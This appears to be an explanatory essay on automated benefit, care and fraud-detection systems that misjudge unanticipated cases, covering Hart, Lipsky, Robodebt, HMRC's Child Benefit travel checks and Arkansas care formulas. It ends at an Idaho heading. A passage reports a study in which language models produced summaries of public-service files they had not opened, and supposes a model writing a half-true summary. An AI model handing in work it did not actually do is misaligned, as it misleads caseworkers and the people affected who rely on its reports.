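# When people fall outside what an automated system's designers anticipated

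## What it means to fall outside a system's design

Governments, lenders and landlords use automated systems to help decide who gets a benefit, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, who can borrow and who can rent. Designers build these systems around the people they expect when they choose the questions on a form, write the conditions a claimant must meet, or gather past cases for software to find patterns in. Sooner or later, someone applies whose relevant circumstances the system's rules, data or training examples did not provide for. Such a person is an *unanticipated case*.

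A person who falls outside a system's design may be quite ordinary, because the phrase describes the design. For example, a form that assumes every child lives with a parent or a court-appointed guardian misses many families. In the United States, 2.5 million children live with relatives rather than their parents, and only 5% of them are in foster homes, according to Brookings. The US Administration for Community Living estimates that at least ten times as many children are in informal family care as in formal care.

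### Bugs, typing errors and deliberate exclusions

Decisions also go wrong for other reasons. A *coding bug* makes software do something its designers did not intend, such as adding a deduction it should subtract. A *data-entry error* puts a false value in a field that could have held the true one. In an *intended exclusion*, lawmakers considered a group and decided not to pay it. In a purely unanticipated case, the code runs as written, nobody has mistyped anything, and nobody decided that this person should lose out.

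Real cases are less clear-cut, and people sometimes benefit from the confusion. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) recounts how staff at Stanford Medical Center blamed a "very complex algorithm" when its system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. The software had followed the rules that decision-makers gave it, so calling the result a malfunction shifted blame away from whoever wrote those rules.

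An oversight can also become a choice. Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, adds up a claimant's earnings over a monthly assessment period and reduces the award to match. Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, was paid on the last working day of each month. According to Inside Housing, her assessment period ran from the last day of one month to the penultimate day of the next. When a month ended on a weekend, she was paid early, so two salaries fell in one period and none in the next. Her award dropped and then rose sharply. The problem affected up to 85,000 claimants.

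*Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's commentary on the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in the case, calls the double counting an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. By then the government knew about the problem and was resisting a fix that it priced at £7.35 million or more, so leaving the gap open was a decision, whether or not the designers had foreseen it at launch. Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors, quote Lord Justice Underhill, who found the shift in pay dates common and entirely predictable. The court held that the failure to cater for it was unlawful.

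A deliberate exclusion and an accidental omission can look identical from outside. AARP, the US organisation for older people, quotes the head of a Virginia charity who describes grandparents with informal arrangements as "not eligible for benefits". If a legislature decided that only adults with court papers may claim, the exclusion is deliberate and the grandparents' remedy is political. Other laws do cover adults without court papers. Washington State DSHS's *Non-Needy Relative, In Loco Parentis, and Legal Guardian Grant* opens cash help to relatives, and potentially to other adults acting "in the place of a parent", and lists legal guardians under a separate programme. If a Washington form had boxes only for parents and guardians, that would be an omission, because it would exclude people who are eligible under the law.

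### Why no rule foresees everyone

Better drafting would reduce the problem but not end it, for a reason Aristotle gives in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are written in universal terms, he observes, but on some matters no universal statement is correct, so lawmakers settle for what is usually true. When the general wording fits a case badly, equity corrects the law by supplying what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

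The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the modern version of this problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses plainly count as vehicles, but a child's electric toy car might or might not. Hart calls this uncertainty *open texture* and attributes it to two handicaps that every rule-maker has. Rule-makers can't know all the facts that will arise, and their aims stay partly undecided until those facts do. Someone who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet had not considered whether quiet mattered more than children's play. A rule-maker can still fix the definition of a vehicle in advance, but only by settling such questions "in the dark".

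Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, went further. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. Hart's more modest claim is enough to explain the problem with software. A program has to do something with the toy car, even if it only halts, and its author decided what it would do, knowingly or not, before the toy car arrived.

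### Officials and algorithms at the gap

In public services, a junior employee usually handles the cases that the rules didn't anticipate. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these workers *street-level bureaucrats*. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) defines them as public employees who deal constantly with citizens, have considerable independence on the job and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. Its main examples are police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) argues that their individual decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually get. Managers cannot remove this discretion, because much of the work is too complicated to reduce to set procedures and because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality.

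Discretion was especially useful in the US Veterans Administration's hospitals, where the rules barred doctors from treating outpatients except to prepare them for admission. The doctors appear to have put patients who needed care but not a hospital bed on the pre-admission list, and few of those patients were ever admitted. When the agency permitted outpatient treatment, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months.

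Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) apply Lipsky's idea to software in *Street–Level Algorithms*. They point out that a content filter or a bail-recommendation tool now applies a general policy to particular people, as a clerk once did, and that its outputs become the policy in effect. Their central claim is that an official who meets a strange case can notice that it is strange, ask what the policy is for, and redraw the line between eligible and ineligible before deciding, whereas an algorithm can be corrected only afterward. An algorithm applies a *decision boundary*, the line that separates inputs leading to one output from inputs leading to another. Its rules or training fixed that line beforehand, so even a strange case falls on one side and gets the corresponding output. By the time the person complains or engineers retrain the model, the system may have processed hundreds of thousands of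 other cases.

Their clearest illustration is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about action against their breastfeeding photographs, the company changed its policy to allow them, and its moderation team then met questions nobody had considered. Does it count if the baby is not feeding? What if an adult is at the breast? The team argued each one out and refined the rule before applying it. The image-recognition software that Facebook later adopted sorted such pictures by whatever boundary its training had produced. (The comparison flatters humans a little, since this team had the authority to rewrite the rule and most clerks do not.)

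Alkhatib and Bernstein give two reasons why more training data doesn't fully solve the problem. The first is that culture changes. YouTube's software withdrew advertising from videos with "transgender" in the title and restored it when their makers deleted the word. Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest that the software's training data did not yet reflect the distinction between gender and sex. The second is that some people have rare combinations of traits. Each further trait that matters makes a person's exact combination less likely, so a data set a hundred times larger might contain only one more person like them. Confidence scores give limited protection against these errors, because models can misclassify novel cases with high confidence. This argument implies that even a perfectly fair and transparent algorithm would still get new cases wrong.

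They therefore suggest forms of recourse, such as appeals to someone other than the people or the model behind the first decision, and compensation for lost income. They would also show a person the past cases that the system treated as most similar to hers, so that she could explain how she differs. Under later proposals for a right to be an exception, decision-makers would consider whether she is an exception before they decide.

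The main reply is that discretion also lets prejudice in. Alkhatib and Bernstein concede this, and Lipsky's own material provides strong evidence for it. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects by race, adopted a rule that offered each applicant places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who preferred to serve elderly white tenants discriminated by stretching the rule's exceptions, which were meant for unusual cases. They coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and they could help an applicant simply by finding that person's file while others stayed lost. Governments have tended to respond to such abuses with more rules, and, as Harvard Kennedy School notes in an interview on AI in city government, the result has often been rigidity. Software adds to that rigidity. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic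 discretion*, likens AI systems in public administration to indifferent bureaucrats and worries about their uniformity, since an applicant who returns next week might get a different clerk but would face the same program.

A second, less discussed weakness in the contrast is that officials often fail to notice that a case is novel. Lipsky describes a study of legal-aid lawyers, who profess to treat every client individually but worked through standard intake forms. In an average 35-minute interview, the lawyers interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted them 3.8 times. The lawyers talked over clients who tried to tell their stories in their own way. A form can hide what is unusual about a person from an official as easily as from a machine. Alkhatib and Bernstein are still right that an official with some authority and a few spare minutes *can* reconsider in time, which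 a system with a fixed boundary cannot do.

### One grandmother, three systems

In an invented example, a grandmother has looked after her seven-year-old grandson since March, when her daughter entered treatment for addiction. The family arranged this among themselves. *Informal Kinship Care*, from the Maryland Department of Human Services, describes this kind of arrangement and states that it requires no legal custody or guardianship. The grandmother earns $2,400 a month and applies online for a child grant of $500 a month. The only options on the form for her relationship to the child are "parent" and "legal guardian".

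Suppose the law follows New York's. NYS Kinship Navigator, an information service for relative carers, explains that a relative's income there does not count towards the child's eligibility unless she receives temporary assistance herself, because relatives have no legal duty to support the child. The right answer is then $500, and an experienced clerk might well reach it. ACL advises carers who lack custody papers to try staff at schools and clinics first, since they may know of a simple affidavit that will do.

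**A rule-based system** applies conditions and formulas that people wrote in advance. Suppose a guardian must enter a court order number, and a parent's grant is $500 minus half of any income above $1,000, with a floor of zero. If she picks "legal guardian", she can't get past the next screen because it requires a number she does not have. This is maddening, but she and anyone she phones will know exactly what happened. If she picks "parent", the program subtracts $700, half of her $1,400 in income above the threshold, from $500 and awards nothing. The letter gives the reason as income that is too high, and a clerk who checks the sum will find it correct. An auditor who later compares records may find a false entry under "relationship" and hold her responsible for it, so that a gap in the design looks like a data-entry error or a lie.

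Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that experts can trace the decisions of hand-coded systems, but that thousands of intersecting rules can become too complex for people to understand. They also warn that a rule anyone can read may still give the wrong result in real circumstances. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment could exclude women on maternity leave.

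**A learned system** gets its formula from past cases. Levy and colleagues distinguish the training algorithm, which finds a pattern linking inputs to outcomes, from the finished model, which applies that pattern to new people. In a simple version the model multiplies each recorded fact x by a fitted weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and converts the sum s into a probability:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

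p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the agency investigates for fraud every application with p above 0.7. The form recorded every past applicant as a parent or a guardian, so the model has no weight for "grandmother". Her situation appears in the data only indirectly, through a 55-year age gap between claimant and child, a different surname, and the lack of a birth certificate naming her. If those features were associated with false claims in the past, she might score 0.8. The formula cannot output "no comparable case", because any complete set of numbers yields a probability. Hart's chapter describes the difficulty of learning from examples. A father can teach his son to behave in church by stating the rule, or by taking off his own hat and telling the boy to look, but a boy who has only the example must work out which parts of it matter. The same difficulty arises in training a model, because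 training data consist of examples.

The official sees a score of 0.8 and can't tell her case from any other with that score. An investigator who visits will probably understand the household within minutes, but by then the family will have gone some weeks without money. If she scores 0.2, nobody visits, and the parent formula turns her down as before.

**A general-purpose model** is a large language model, trained on broad text, that builds its answer by repeatedly calculating which word or fragment is likely to come next. If the form has a comment box and the grandmother writes that she has had her grandson since March and has no court papers, the model can use that sentence even if its designers never anticipated her situation. A good answer to the caseworker would be that neither option fits and that the rules for relative carers apply. Neither of the other systems can do this, and it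 challenges Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument, which explicitly assumes that algorithms need feedback or retraining before they can change. A language model can work through the purpose of a rule before it answers, though experiments are needed to establish whether models do so dependably.

Such a model can make mistakes in fluent prose. When filling in the agency's two-option template, it might write that the applicant is the boy's legal guardian and has cared for him since March, which is only half true. A caseworker who reads the summary instead of the comment has no reason to look further, and the grandmother may never see the summary.

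Early tests give some grounds for the worry. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten language models simulated public-service files and asked them for a short summary. The models produced a document or other work in 86% of runs but opened the substantive records in only half. Most of the ten were small or older models, so these rates are little evidence of how the best current ones would perform. Still, a summary of unread files can look normal, which makes the failure hard to notice. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that a locally run model was worse at picking out relevant child-welfare notes in long, complicated cases, where relevance shifts as a family's circumstances change.

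Automated systems can also treat blank answers inconsistently. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small models each rank homeless households by need twice, using the households' questionnaires. The two rankings from the same model agreed only weakly in most comparisons, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.48 on a scale where 1 means identical order. In one model's rankings of single adults, a missing answer about living arrangements was among the most influential items both times, but it raised priority in one ranking and lowered it in the other. An applicant who leaves a question blank because no option fits her could therefore gain or lose priority at random.

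The zero award to a "parent" and the fluent note about a "guardian" are both *silent failures*, meaning wrong results that look like ordinary ones, so nothing prompts the official or the applicant to question them. The screen that demanded a court order number also failed, but everyone involved could see that it had. The difference matters for the appeals that Alkhatib and Bernstein propose as a remedy, because an appeal begins when somebody suspects a mistake, and the grandmother's letter, which is polite and has correct arithmetic, gives her no reason to suspect one.

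## How Robodebt and UK child benefit checks filled gaps in the records

*Data matching* means comparing records that agencies keep for different purposes and acting on what the comparison suggests. A benefit agency can use it to check millions of claims without bothering claimants. It works well when the records contain the fact the agency needs. When they don't, the agency uses a *default*, an assumption in place of the missing fact.

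Two governments filled gaps in their records with assumptions that counted against claimants. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) had people's earnings for the year but not for each fortnight, so it spread each person's earnings evenly across the year. In a 2025 crackdown on Child Benefit, British officials stopped payments where they found a record of a flight out of the UK but none of a flight back.

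### Income averaging in Robodebt

Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, pays working-age benefits each fortnight and reduces them according to what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only annual figures from employers. Long before Robodebt, Centrelink compared its own records with these figures, and when they differed, officials often asked the employer for payslips before claiming any money back. Under Robodebt, Centrelink sent the claimant an automated letter instead. If the claimant didn't provide fortnightly figures, the software used *income averaging*, which meant dividing the annual total evenly across fortnights and recalculating the benefit from the result.

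Take an illustrative benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (earnings − 100)

A woman earns A$1,300 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims for the next 13 fortnights with no earnings. She reports zero each time, truthfully, and receives the full A$600. The tax office has a single number for her year, which is 13 × 1,300 = A$16,900. The software spreads it over 26 fortnights:

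assumed earnings = 16,900 ÷ 26 = A$650 a fortnight

assumed benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (650 − 100) = A$325 a fortnight

assumed overpayment = 600 − 325 = A$275 a fortnight

debt = 13 × 275 = A$3,575

She owes nothing. The tax figure and the arithmetic are correct. The only error is the assumption that she was earning in months when she had no job.

Averaging can also undercharge. Suppose a man with the same wages claimed for all 26 fortnights and declared none of his earnings. He was entitled to nothing in the 13 fortnights he worked, so he owes 13 × 600 = A$7,800, but averaging would bill him for only 26 × 275 = A$7,150. That is A$650 less than he owes, while the honest claimant is charged A$3,575. Averaging is reliable only for someone whose pay was the same all year, which is a poor assumption for people on unemployment benefit, since they usually claim because their pay has stopped.

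Recipients could avoid the calculation by producing payslips, sometimes for jobs that had ended five or more years earlier. Casual workers with several employers had the most payslips to find. Social security law let the government recover only money that a person owed, yet Centrelink in effect presumed the debt and left the claimant to disprove it. Katherine Prygodicz, the Sydney woman who launched the class action against the scheme, twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

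Robodebt wrongly claimed almost A$2 billion from around 450,000 people, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634*, the judgment approving the first settlement, gives lower figures of more than A$1.7 billion and about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

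### What the courts and the Royal Commission found

The government stopped averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper evidence for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student. In 2020 it promised refunds. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* summarises the June 2021 settlement of the class action. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, to stop pursuing the invalid debts of certain group members, and to accept court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

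None of this established what officials had known. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, took that up and reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal put to Cabinet left the problem out. Robodebt therefore stopped being an oversight very early. As with Universal Credit's paydays, people in government knew about the gap and left it open. (The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since found that officials did not follow the Robodebt recommendations in aged care.)

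The new evidence led the claimants' lawyers in the class action to appeal against their own 2021 settlement and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials knowingly or recklessly act outside their powers. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. The headnote to the judgment lists "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence" among its subjects.

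Under the new settlement, about 125,000 registered claimants share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the affair's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Parliament also had to pass a law so that the compensation would not count as income and reduce recipients' benefits. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the law received royal assent on 18 September.

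The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned group members that they would get nothing from the settlement unless they registered by 6 March 2026. The number who registered is small compared with the roughly 450,000 people caught up in the scheme, though not all of those 450,000 were necessarily eligible.

### From an airline record to a stopped payment

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after HMRC approves a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. Parents who move abroad without reporting it can therefore keep receiving money for years. The fullest account of how HMRC tried to find these parents is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National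 Audit Office, the UK's independent spending auditor.

HMRC first sent claimants' names, dates of birth, National Insurance numbers and addresses to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with the passenger details that airlines submit before international flights. It had little else to use, because the UK does not currently collect border-control data on people leaving. It then told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

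HMRC excluded people who had died, had stopped claiming, were already under enquiry or were working abroad for the Crown. For each of the others, staff opened an enquiry, stopped the payments immediately, and posted a letter giving the parent a month to prove that she lived in the UK. If she didn't reply, HMRC ended the claim. Between August and October 2025 it opened 23,794 of these enquiries.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the travel data could not establish residence by themselves. Airlines submit the details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes Sharna Vincent, from the north-east of England, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023. She fell seriously ill and spent eight weeks in hospital. Two years later HMRC wrote to her that it had information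 she had left the country, stopped her Child Benefit, and said it might reclaim past payments. A cancelled holiday looked the same as emigration in the data because the records showed an outbound flight but no return.

The other large gap was in Northern Ireland. Dublin Airport has cheaper and more frequent flights than Belfast, a bus between the two cities takes under two hours, and nobody checks passports at the land border. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother, originally from Italy, who flew to Italy from Belfast for a short break and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had a record of her leaving the UK but none of her return, and she said she felt as if she were in a "Kafkaesque process".

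The default fitted Northern Ireland badly. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 of them (90%) turned out to be eligible, according to the final figures its chief executive gave Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter (Marks, 2026).

People who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had the same problem, since the Home Office matched only flights. Some errors had no such explanation. Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day family holiday in 2023, and HMRC still told him it had no record of his return.

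The Home Office had also searched the previous five years of travel, whereas the pilot had covered only 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer search led HMRC to open enquiries into claims for children who had not yet been born at the time of the supposed absence.

### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC had piloted the checks in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. As a safeguard, experienced staff searched HMRC's Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records for evidence that a claimant was still employed in the UK before contacting anyone. This removed 12% of the matches, and HMRC did not contact those families.

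HMRC meant to use staff with compliance experience from its tax credits work for the full rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement. A payment might be a pension or come from an international employer whose staff work abroad, and a company director can appear on a UK payroll while living elsewhere. HMRC decided the payroll check was too complicated for newcomers, and at a workshop in May 2025 its staff moved it to the end of the enquiry, when child benefit payments would already have stopped.

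Alkhatib and Bernstein value the chance to notice a strange case in time. The pilot's payroll check gave officials some of that chance, but the rollout omitted the check because of a staffing problem. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff made each decision to suspend payments. Without the payroll check, however, those staff had little to look at except the match.

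Nobody senior had to approve the change. An internal audit found that the project had no single senior owner and that staff had made key decisions without a formal risk assessment. HMRC also did not tell the cross-government board that had approved the data sharing about the change, because it considered its internal procedures outside the board's remit. Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, called it a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

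The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the two stages as of April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

(The pilot's payroll check appears here as 13% because the table leaves out a few matches that HMRC had removed for other reasons.)

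In the first rollout, 59% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were either confirmed as eligible or cleared by the payroll check. HMRC cleared the 5,327 people in the second group in the autumn, using records it had held all along. The payroll check would very probably have spared Vincent, who had worked for the same company for 30 years and told the helpline so. It would not have helped Jessica Paine, a self-employed university lecturer whose work trip to Mexico had fallen through, because PAYE does not cover the self-employed.

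All of these percentages are uncertain. HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't reply, so some of the "ineligible" may be eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up. The number of claimants it counts as ineligible fell from about 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July as people asked it to reconsider. Some people living abroad may also have passed the checks, because once the problems became public HMRC let claimants confirm their residence by phone without documents, and the simplified payroll check it brought back gave claimants the benefit of the doubt.

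Both sides also misjudged the scheme while it was running. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes a paper from mid-November 2025 in which HMRC still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible. The same article reports that by the end of December more than 17,000 families had proved legitimate and only 4.3% had claimed wrongly. But Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* shows that 17,048 was the number whose payments had *resumed*. By late July 2026, with about 100 cases open, HMRC had confirmed only some 14,400 as eligible, so it must have restored payments to more than 2,000 people it later judged ineligible. The proportion of ineligible claimants had looked small in December because the easy, eligible cases closed first.

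### Stopping the money before asking

HMRC had reasons for suspending payments at the outset. In the pilot, 61% of the people under enquiry were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, so most suspensions would be correct. The internal paper that The Detail obtained gives "prompting customers to contact us" as another reason for stopping the money. That probably works, but it means HMRC withheld families' income to get them to reply.

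When the proportion of ineligible claimants fell to 39%, the first reason no longer held, because a parent whose payments had been suspended was now more likely to be eligible than not. HMRC's assessment before the rollout had predicted only a small administrative burden for such parents. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates. HMRC backdated the payments once it was satisfied that a parent was eligible, but families could not use that money to buy food while they waited. HMRC completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of the year, but it could not tell the auditors the average wait.

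A rough calculation suggests that HMRC saved little by suspending payments before it asked questions. If every ineligible claimant had two children, paying them all for one more month during the enquiries would have cost about £1.8 million, which HMRC could have tried to recover. That is 3% of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved from the first rollout. If the eligible families also had two children each, every month of suspension withheld about £2.8 million from them.

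The letter made matters worse for parents who had flown to Europe. People covered by the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement can sometimes claim while living in an EU country, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. So HMRC sent a 14-page letter with over 70 questions to every claimant who appeared to have travelled to the European Economic Area, including British citizens who had gone on holiday for a week. Claimants who appeared to have travelled elsewhere got a six-page letter. HMRC had not tested the longer letter or shown it to its own customer service specialists.

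To prove UK residence, a parent had to supply return tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records, but someone who had never travelled had no return tickets. Vincent compared proving her residence to having to prove that she wasn't the tooth fairy.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low totals for complaints and compensation. Those totals are weak evidence that few people suffered, because claimants had to seek compensation and show financial loss or distress, and most would have been glad just to see their payments start again.

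### The case for the checks, and the 2026 redesign

The checks still serve a purpose. HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, and one of the main causes is parents moving abroad without reporting it. Even the botched rollout identified more than 9,000 people whom HMRC judges to have been claiming wrongly. Based on the pilot, HMRC projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the Treasury usually expects. The main alternative would be to ask all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their claims periodically, which would bother far more people. The auditors concluded that HMRC should keep trying such methods.

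HMRC had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year, but now estimates £60 million from the first rollout. Marks expects the five-year total to be below the original estimate.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC stops payments, and another month before it ends the claim. HMRC has restored the payroll check at the start of the process. The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records in the data match. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to the Republic, along with claims for children born after the supposed absence. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and parents can upload it online.

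The new form also has an option for people who did not travel as planned. They sign a declaration but must still send evidence of where they live. The 2025 form had no such option, and people like Vincent had to answer questions about a journey they never made.

By late July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claims. The final proportion of ineligible claims could be higher if the easy, eligible cases are again closing first. HMRC's argument for suspending payments first depends on whether parents reply more slowly while they are still being paid, and it's too early to tell whether they do.

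Self-employed parents still have less protection than employees because HMRC has not yet found another source that reliably confirms residence. It has looked at self-assessment tax records and border entry data. Marks also proposes to have the Home Office search a longer period of travel to recover some of the lost savings, with safeguards for absences before the claim.

### How the errors came to light

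HMRC admitted its mistake within about three months of starting, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. The suspensions did harm, but they partly explain the difference, because parents noticed when the money stopped. The letters that followed also contained specific statements about their own lives, with a date and often a destination, which they could see at once were false.

Calls to HMRC rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 13% at the end of the month, and reporters and MPs began hearing the same stories in October. HMRC's routine measures had not revealed the problem. They tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, and total complaints about Child Benefit did not rise. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of October, but the process kept running until the end of the month. It opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than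 in any other week.

A Robodebt letter was much harder to contradict, and many people simply paid. The woman in the worked example would have seen a correct annual income of A$16,900 and a debt from a year she might barely remember. To find the error, she would have had to know that the software had spread her wages over months when she wasn't working, and that the law did not allow this.

Robodebt's problems were public by early 2017, when recipients were comparing their letters and newspapers were explaining the averaging. But the government could still treat each wrong debt as a dispute about one person's payslips. It withdrew or reduced many debts when people produced their payslips, and kept using the method for everyone else. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, began ruling that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal,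 and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so his rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases.

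## How formulas set home-care support in Arkansas and Australia

Robodebt and the Child Benefit checks went wrong because officials relied on incomplete records. In home care, an agency can usually get the missing information by asking. A nurse or other trained assessor visits a disabled or older person and records how they wash, eat and get out of bed. Several governments then use software to turn those answers into a number of hours of care or an annual budget. Some people still fall outside the design, because an assessor can see things that the form has no question for and the formula does not count.

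### From answers to hours

The software converts the assessor's answers into scores, uses the scores to put the person in a category, and looks up the award for that category. In an invented version, the assessor rates how much help a man needs with four tasks, from 0 for none to 4 for complete help:

score = moving in bed + getting up + using the toilet + eating

People who score 0 to 5 get 10 hours of care a week, those who score 6 to 10 get 20, and those who score 11 to 16 get 35. Anyone with an illness on a special list moves up one category.

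If the man scores 3, 3, 3 and 2, his total is 11 and he gets 35 hours. If a different assessor had rated his difficulty in getting up as 2, his total would be 10 and he would get 20 hours. That one-point disagreement reduces his care by 15 hours a week, while a man whose score rises from 6 to 10 gains no hours. A rare illness that takes up hours of a carer's day adds nothing to his award if it isn't on the list. His assessor may know that 20 hours is too few, but that only helps him if she can change the result.

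### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgement

Arkansas pays for home aides through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Until 2016, nurses set each person's hours using their own judgement. The state then adopted a formula from interRAI, an international network of researchers who design health assessments. The formula used about 60 items from a longer questionnaire to sort people into 23 groups, each with its own number of hours.

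Colin Lecher's 2018 article for The Verge, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. She had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. After a 2016 assessment she was entitled to 32, although her condition had not improved. Lecher found that scoring a three instead of a four on a few assessment items could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

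Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began keeping a list of absurd results. One item on the assessment covered foot problems, which can require care such as regular dressing of an infected sore. According to De Liban, an assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but whoever wrote the question presumably expected "no problem" to mean a healthy foot and had not provided for someone without a foot. Lecher does not report how the answer affected the person's hours of care, so the example is better evidence of how a form can fail to account for someone's situation than of how much harm resulted.

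Other errors in Arkansas were coding bugs. The company that set up the software had used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The formula's designers had allowed for both conditions, but a person with cerebral palsy whose hours fell could not have told whether the cause was a bug, a gap in the design or a deliberate cut. The errors emerged because lawyers forced the state to explain the formula in court.

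Existing recipients in Arkansas knew that something had changed. Dobbs had lived on 56 hours of care and could tell what 32 would mean, while the woman with the Robodebt letter had no similar way to judge her debt. A new applicant in Arkansas would have had no earlier allocation to compare with.

### What the Arkansas lawsuits achieved

Legal Aid sued in both federal and state court. In the federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a judge ruled in 2016 that the state's letters did not adequately explain the cuts, and required the state to send better notices. The ruling helped people appeal but left the formula in use.

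The state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, went further. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula. The plaintiffs had lost an average of 43% of their care hours, and some had gone without food, sat in soiled clothes, or missed the regular turning that prevents bedsores. The legal argument concerned procedure. State agencies must announce a new rule and invite public comment before adopting it, and the department had not properly announced that a formula would replace nurses' discretion. In May 2018, a county judge barred the formula permanently.

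Neither court ruled that the formula measured people's needs badly. Arkansas lost on procedure, so in principle it could have reintroduced the same formula by announcing it correctly. Instead, in 2019 it moved to a different assessment and a set of standard times for each care task. The litigation therefore ended one formula without settling how much an assessor's judgement should count.

### Hearings and the secret formula in Idaho

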